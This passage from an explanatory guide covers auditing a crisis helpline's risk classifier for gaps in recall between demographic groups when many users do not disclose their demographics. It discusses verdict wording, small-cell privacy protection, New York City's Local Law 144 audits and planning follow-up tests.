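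The overall disclosure rate appears above the table because the service can't calculate a rate for each group without knowing how many of that group's members left the question blank. The verdict is "gap shown" if the gap's interval lies entirely beyond the margin, "equivalence shown" if it lies entirely within the margin, and "undetermined" otherwise.

The last row shows whether the classifier works differently for users who did not answer. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of published audits of hiring software, recommends such a row. Its authors also had trouble comparing one year's audits with the next, because many audits did not state which version of the tool the auditor had tested. A note under the table should give the version of the classifier, the dates of the conversations, and whether the intervals account for repeat users, which the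 intervals in this table do not.

### Wording the verdicts

Most people will read the summary and not the table, so the sentences need as much care as the numbers.

| Verdict | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Gap shown (D) | "Among users who answered the question, the classifier caught 68% of positives in group D and 80% in group A. The gap is larger than the 5 points we had set as acceptable." | "The classifier discriminates against group D." |
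| Equivalence shown (B) | "Among users who answered the question, recall for group B was within 5 points of recall for group A." | "The classifier is fair to group B." |
| Undetermined (C) | "The classifier caught 74 of 100 positives in group C. The gap from group A could be anything from 1 point in the group's favour to 14 points against it, so we can't yet say whether it is acceptable." | "We found no significant difference for group C." |

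The unsound sentence about group D gives a cause for the gap, but labelling errors or more borderline cases could also have produced it. The sentence about group B is too broad, since the auditor tested one metric for one label, and only on users who disclosed their demographics. The sentence about group C is the most misleading of the three because it is literally true. It would be equally true of group K, where the data are consistent with a gap of 44 points.

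Gerchick and colleagues found several careless verdicts in published audits. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. They recommend that auditors publish the rules they use to turn numbers into a verdict. One sentence is enough to state the rule for the table above.

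### Keeping or dropping small groups

There is a reasonable case for dropping group K, because readers tend to remember the 0.75 and forget the interval, and a journalist could base a headline on a single missed conversation. But if the row disappears, readers may assume that the audit covered everyone, and the people running the service lose a reminder that they know almost nothing about these users. Dropping small groups also makes the classifier look better, because these groups often have the most extreme scores, so an auditor can shrink the largest reported gap by raising the minimum group size.

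In a study of incomplete demographic data, Tomar kept only groups with at least 25 rows of test data. On average, this removed about six of 18 possible combinations of race and sex. The minimum also does little to make recall estimates reliable, since 25 conversations at the example service would contain two or three positives.

The best compromise is to keep every group in the table with its counts, interval and verdict, but omit the point estimate of recall for groups with fewer than about ten positives. The auditor should also avoid sorting rows by score or naming a "worst-served group" based on small differences. When Tomar reran an ordinary model with a different random seed, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy changed in 58.4% of the cases examined.

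### Protecting the people in small cells

The better reason to hide a number is that it could expose someone. For example, a public report might state that a crisis line had three conversations with deaf First Nations users and that all three were positives for suicide risk. Anyone who knows that a particular deaf First Nations teenager texted the service would then learn that the teenager was at risk, even if no name or transcript leaked.

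Withholding counts below a minimum cell size prevents the simplest cases in which a published table reveals information about an individual. Thresholds of 5 or 10 are common in health statistics, and the service has to apply its threshold to every count, including positives and misses. With a threshold of 10, the public version of group K's row would read "fewer than 10 positives, undetermined". The service can keep the full table internally for the people who make decisions about the classifier.

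If the report hides only group K's figures but gives the total number of positives among disclosers, readers can find K's four positives by subtraction. The service then has to hide a second cell or round the total. Frequent updates can also expose individuals. If a group goes from 12 positives in March to 13 in April, readers learn of one person's crisis, so annual publication is safer than a live dashboard.

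The threshold can also prevent the report from giving a good result exactly. If the classifier missed only four of a group's 100 positives, reporting a recall of 0.96 would reveal the number of misses, which is below 10. The report can say "recall above 0.90" instead.

Added noise is an alternative with a mathematical guarantee. Under differential privacy, the service adds a random number to each count before publishing it. A parameter, ε, limits how much one conversation can affect the result. If ε is 1, including or excluding any single conversation changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most 2.7. For a simple count, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Here is what it does to recall if the service adds noise separately to the numbers of caught and missed positives:

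| Caught and missed | Standard error from chance | Extra error from the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 74 and 26 | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.145 | 0.11 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The noise hardly matters with 100 positives, but with four it is larger than the sampling error. The calculation also assumes that each user contributes one conversation. Protecting a user who may have contributed five requires five times as much noise, which would exceed the sampling error even for group C. For an annual table with a few groups, hiding and rounding are easier to explain and usually sufficient. Noise is more useful for a service that publishes many overlapping tables, though each additional table requires more noise.

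### New York City's rule for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 forces organisations to make these choices in public. It bars employers from using automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor computes the selection rate, which is the share of candidates the tool moves forward, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

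An audit that compares only selection rates would be inadequate for a crisis line, because selection rates don't measure whether the classifier was right. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 conversations, 100 of them positive, and the classifier flags 125 conversations in each group. The impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the other's, is 1. But if the flagged conversations include 80 of the positives in the first group and only 50 in the second, recall is 0.80 for the first group and 0.50 for the second.

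The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, added two of the rule's provisions on scarce data after public comments on its second draft, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). These let an auditor leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and require the auditor to state how many people the tool assessed whose category is unknown. The codified text, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, matches the 2023 version, which the city's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists as adopted.

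The 2% exclusion applies only to the impact ratio. The summary must still give the excluded category's number of applicants and selection rate, along with the auditor's reasons for the exclusion. A reader can therefore calculate the missing ratio by dividing one published rate by another.

A percentage is still the wrong kind of cut-off, because the reliability of a score depends on the count. One worked example in the rule has only 168 applicants, so a group of four exceeds 2%, and the table includes impact ratios for four Pacific Islander men and four Pacific Islander women. At the example service, group C supplies 1% of disclosers' conversations, so an auditor could leave out its ratio even though it has 1,000 conversations. That is a far larger count than for any group in the city's examples except men and women as a whole.

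The rule's other example shows how unstable the ratios are. Seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women move forward, a ratio of 0.789, just below 0.80. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule doesn't require confidence intervals or set a minimum cell size to protect applicants' privacy.

An auditor may use test data when an employer has too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, but must explain where the test data came from. The rule doesn't define "statistically significant". Gerchick and colleagues found some audits in which the auditor had generated random scores for invented applicants, and others whose test data gave every group the same selection rate, neither of which shows how the tool treats real people.

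### What the New York audits show

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Of these, 83% were missing race or sex data for some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Auditors often used the 2% provision to omit the ratios for Pacific Islander and American Indian applicants. About half of the audits (53%) reported at least one ratio below 0.80.

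To see how much the missing data could matter, the researchers calculated the range of selection rates each group could have if every applicant of unknown race or sex belonged to it. Suppose the tool selected 10 of a group's 20 known applicants, and there are 100 unknown applicants. If the tool rejected all 100, the group's rate is 10 / 120, or 0.08. If it selected them all, the rate is 110 / 120, or 0.92. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. When the researchers instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

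The employer can narrow the range without collecting more data, because it knows how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If the tool selected 40 of the 100, the group's lowest possible rate is 10 / 80, or 0.13, which assumes that the group includes all 60 rejected applicants and none of the 40 selected. The highest is 50 / 60, or 0.83, which assumes the reverse. The range is still far too wide to be useful for such a small group.

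Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 published audit reports. The researchers suspected that companies were more likely to post favourable results, since unfavourable ones could lead to a lawsuit. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because employers have wide freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools.

Enforcement was weak too. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. In December 2025, a state audit of those reviews found at least 17 potential problems, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Another law firm, WilmerHale, told clients in November 2026 to expect tougher enforcement by the department, which has a new commissioner and more staff (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026).

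All this evidence concerns publication and compliance, and it doesn't show whether the law has made hiring fairer. Gerchick and colleagues note that the law requires no particular action when an audit finds a disparity. For a helpline, the rule's most useful requirement is to count the people whose group is unknown.

### What to disclose when demographic data are incomplete

Some audits also recommend a way to reduce the gaps. Tomar tested whether missing demographic data change that recommendation. The experiment used American census survey data to predict income, employment, public health insurance coverage and whether a person had moved. An automated audit chose between an ordinary model and four methods meant to reduce the gaps.

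Tomar then hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels from the methods and repeated the choice. The recommended method changed in 37.3% of comparisons, less often than when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed (53.8%).

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the new seed also changed which rows the audit sampled, while hiding labels did not. Rerunning the audit with a new seed on the same rows would probably have changed the recommendation less often.

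A more important limit for a service with few disclosers is that Tomar kept every demographic label for the evaluation and used them to compute the group scores and choose a method. The study shows what happens when a mitigation method lacks demographic data, but it doesn't measure how uncertain the group scores become when the auditor lacks that data. The 37.3% is therefore not evidence that an audit can work with 10% disclosure.

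From these experiments Tomar derives a disclosure standard with nine fields:

| Purpose | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| What the audit compared | 1. every method it could have recommended; 2. the selection rule, with its margins and tie-breaker; 3. which methods gave identical predictions |
| What the comparison is worth | 4. how often the result changes with another seed; 5. the share of labels available and the number of unknown records; 6. whether labels are missing more often in some groups |
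| Who bears the cost | 7. gaps between combined groups; 8. accuracy in the worst-off group; 9. which group that is, and how often it changes |

The third field mattered in the experiment. With no labels, the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time. Much of this happened because three of the methods had become identical and the audit chose among them alphabetically. Counting them as one method reduced the figure to 43.7%.

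Fields 5 to 8 apply directly to a helpline that only wants to check its classifier, and the others become relevant when it chooses between several retrained versions. The nine fields don't include the number of positives in each group or an interval around a group's score. A helpline could fill in every field and still present a recall based on four conversations as a fact, so the standard works best as an addition to the results table.

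### Acting on an undetermined verdict

The service still has to decide what to do for group C. If the group accounts for 1% of all positives, including those from people who didn't disclose their demographics, it has about 1,000 a year. A true gap of 0.06 would mean that the classifier misses 60 more people a year than it would with group A's recall, and a gap of 0.14 would mean 140. Those people wait longer for help, whereas acting when there is no gap mostly uses staff time. The service should therefore require less evidence to act than to claim publicly that a gap exists.

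Staff may not need to know the gap to decide on a measure that takes little effort. Suppose they try reading 200 unflagged conversations, from all users, that scored just below the threshold, and find 14 missed positives, or about one for every 14 conversations read (interval about 9 to 24). The team that Swaminathan and colleagues consulted was willing to review twenty false alarms to avoid one missed crisis. By that standard, the extra reading is probably worthwhile whether or not the classifier treats group C equally.

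The auditor should then check that the measure would help the group. If most of group C's 26 missed conversations scored far below the threshold, reading the near misses will do little to help its members. The service would do better to study those 26 conversations and use what it learns to retrain the classifier.

Withdrawing the classifier is a much bigger step, and the right comparison is with the system it replaced, which the auditor can run on the same 100 positives. Suppose the old keyword list caught 55 of them and the classifier caught 74. The classifier caught 25 that the list missed, and missed 6 that the list caught. If the two were equally good, a split as uneven as 25 to 6 would occur less than 0.1% of the time. These 100 conversations were too few to settle whether groups A and C differ, but they are enough to show that group C is better off with the classifier and would be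 harmed by going back. A gap from the old system can persist even when the new one does better, as the Trevor Project's did, so this result justifies keeping the classifier in use but not ending the search for a gap.

Whatever the service decides, staff should keep reading the conversations that the classifier did not flag. The classifier can be used to set the order in which people are answered, but it should never be used to leave someone without an answer. Staff can also label a random sample of unflagged conversations each month, which catches some emergencies the classifier missed and provides labels for the next audit.

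### Separate thresholds for small groups

Giving group C its own threshold, chosen so that its recall matches group A's, can make things worse when the service has few positives from group C. With ten positives, the service would set the threshold at the eighth-highest score among them, so that it catches eight of the ten. The group's threshold then depends on the score of one conversation, and the true recall at that threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.93. With 100 positives, the range would be 0.71 to 0.87.

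The adjustment can go in the wrong direction. Suppose the classifier's true recall for the group is 0.70, but by luck it caught nine or ten of the ten positives in the sample, which would happen about 15% of the time. To bring measured recall down to 0.80, the service would raise the threshold, and the classifier would miss more people in a group it already served worse than the others. If the classifier instead caught unusually few of the ten by chance, the service would lower the threshold too far and send its staff too many false alarms.

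More data don't remove every problem. One of Tomar's methods fitted separate thresholds for each group to equalise their error rates. It reduced the gap between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 percentage points but lowered overall accuracy by 13.3 points. Part of that loss came from a change in the balance between false positives and false negatives. Balanced accuracy, which allows for this change, still fell by 5.7 points overall and by 3.2 points for the worst-off group. The method made the groups more equal largely by making predictions worse for everyone. The software couldn't fit a threshold for a group whose data contained only positives or only negatives, so it merged that group into a larger one.

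Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids these problems, and it works for users who left the form blank.

### The next audit

An undetermined verdict should come with a date and a number of positives for the next test. In Singh and colleagues' formula, the required number depends on how far the true gap exceeds the tolerated one. For the rule used in the table, with a recall of 0.80 in a very large comparison group, the targets for an 80% chance of a clear verdict are:

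| True gap | Verdict sought | Positives needed | Group C's waiting time at 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Gap shown | 141 | 5 months |
| 0.10 | Gap shown | 519 | 4.2 years |
| 0 | Equivalence shown | 548 | 4.5 years |

The service can realistically plan a test for a large gap next year, but the other two conclusions will take longer to reach than the classifier is likely to stay in use. Doubling the disclosure rate would halve the waiting times. For group K, which has four positives a year, even the first target would take more than thirty years to reach. The service should set a different goal for this group, such as asking more users for their demographics or having members of the group review every missed conversation.

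Auditors will naturally look at the scores between audits, but testing them each time raises the chance of a false finding. If an auditor tests each month's data separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding in a year is 46%. If the auditor instead adds new data to the old and tests the combined data ten times, the chance is about 19%. An auditor can also misuse repeated audits to hide a gap, by repeating the audit until the verdict is favourable and publishing only that result.

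The remedy for repeated testing is to fix the number of tests in advance and apply the Bonferroni correction. An auditor who plans two tests would run each at a 2.5% significance level. With 200 positives, which group C should reach in a year, the second test would have about an 84% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.15, but only a one in three chance of detecting a gap of 0.10.

In the meantime, staff can monitor the number of disclosers, the number of positives in each group and the share of conversations flagged, without running any tests. A sudden fall in a group's flag rate after a software update is a good reason to look for a fault. Staff should also investigate each serious miss as soon as they discover it, because they can fix a known fault without proving there is a gap.
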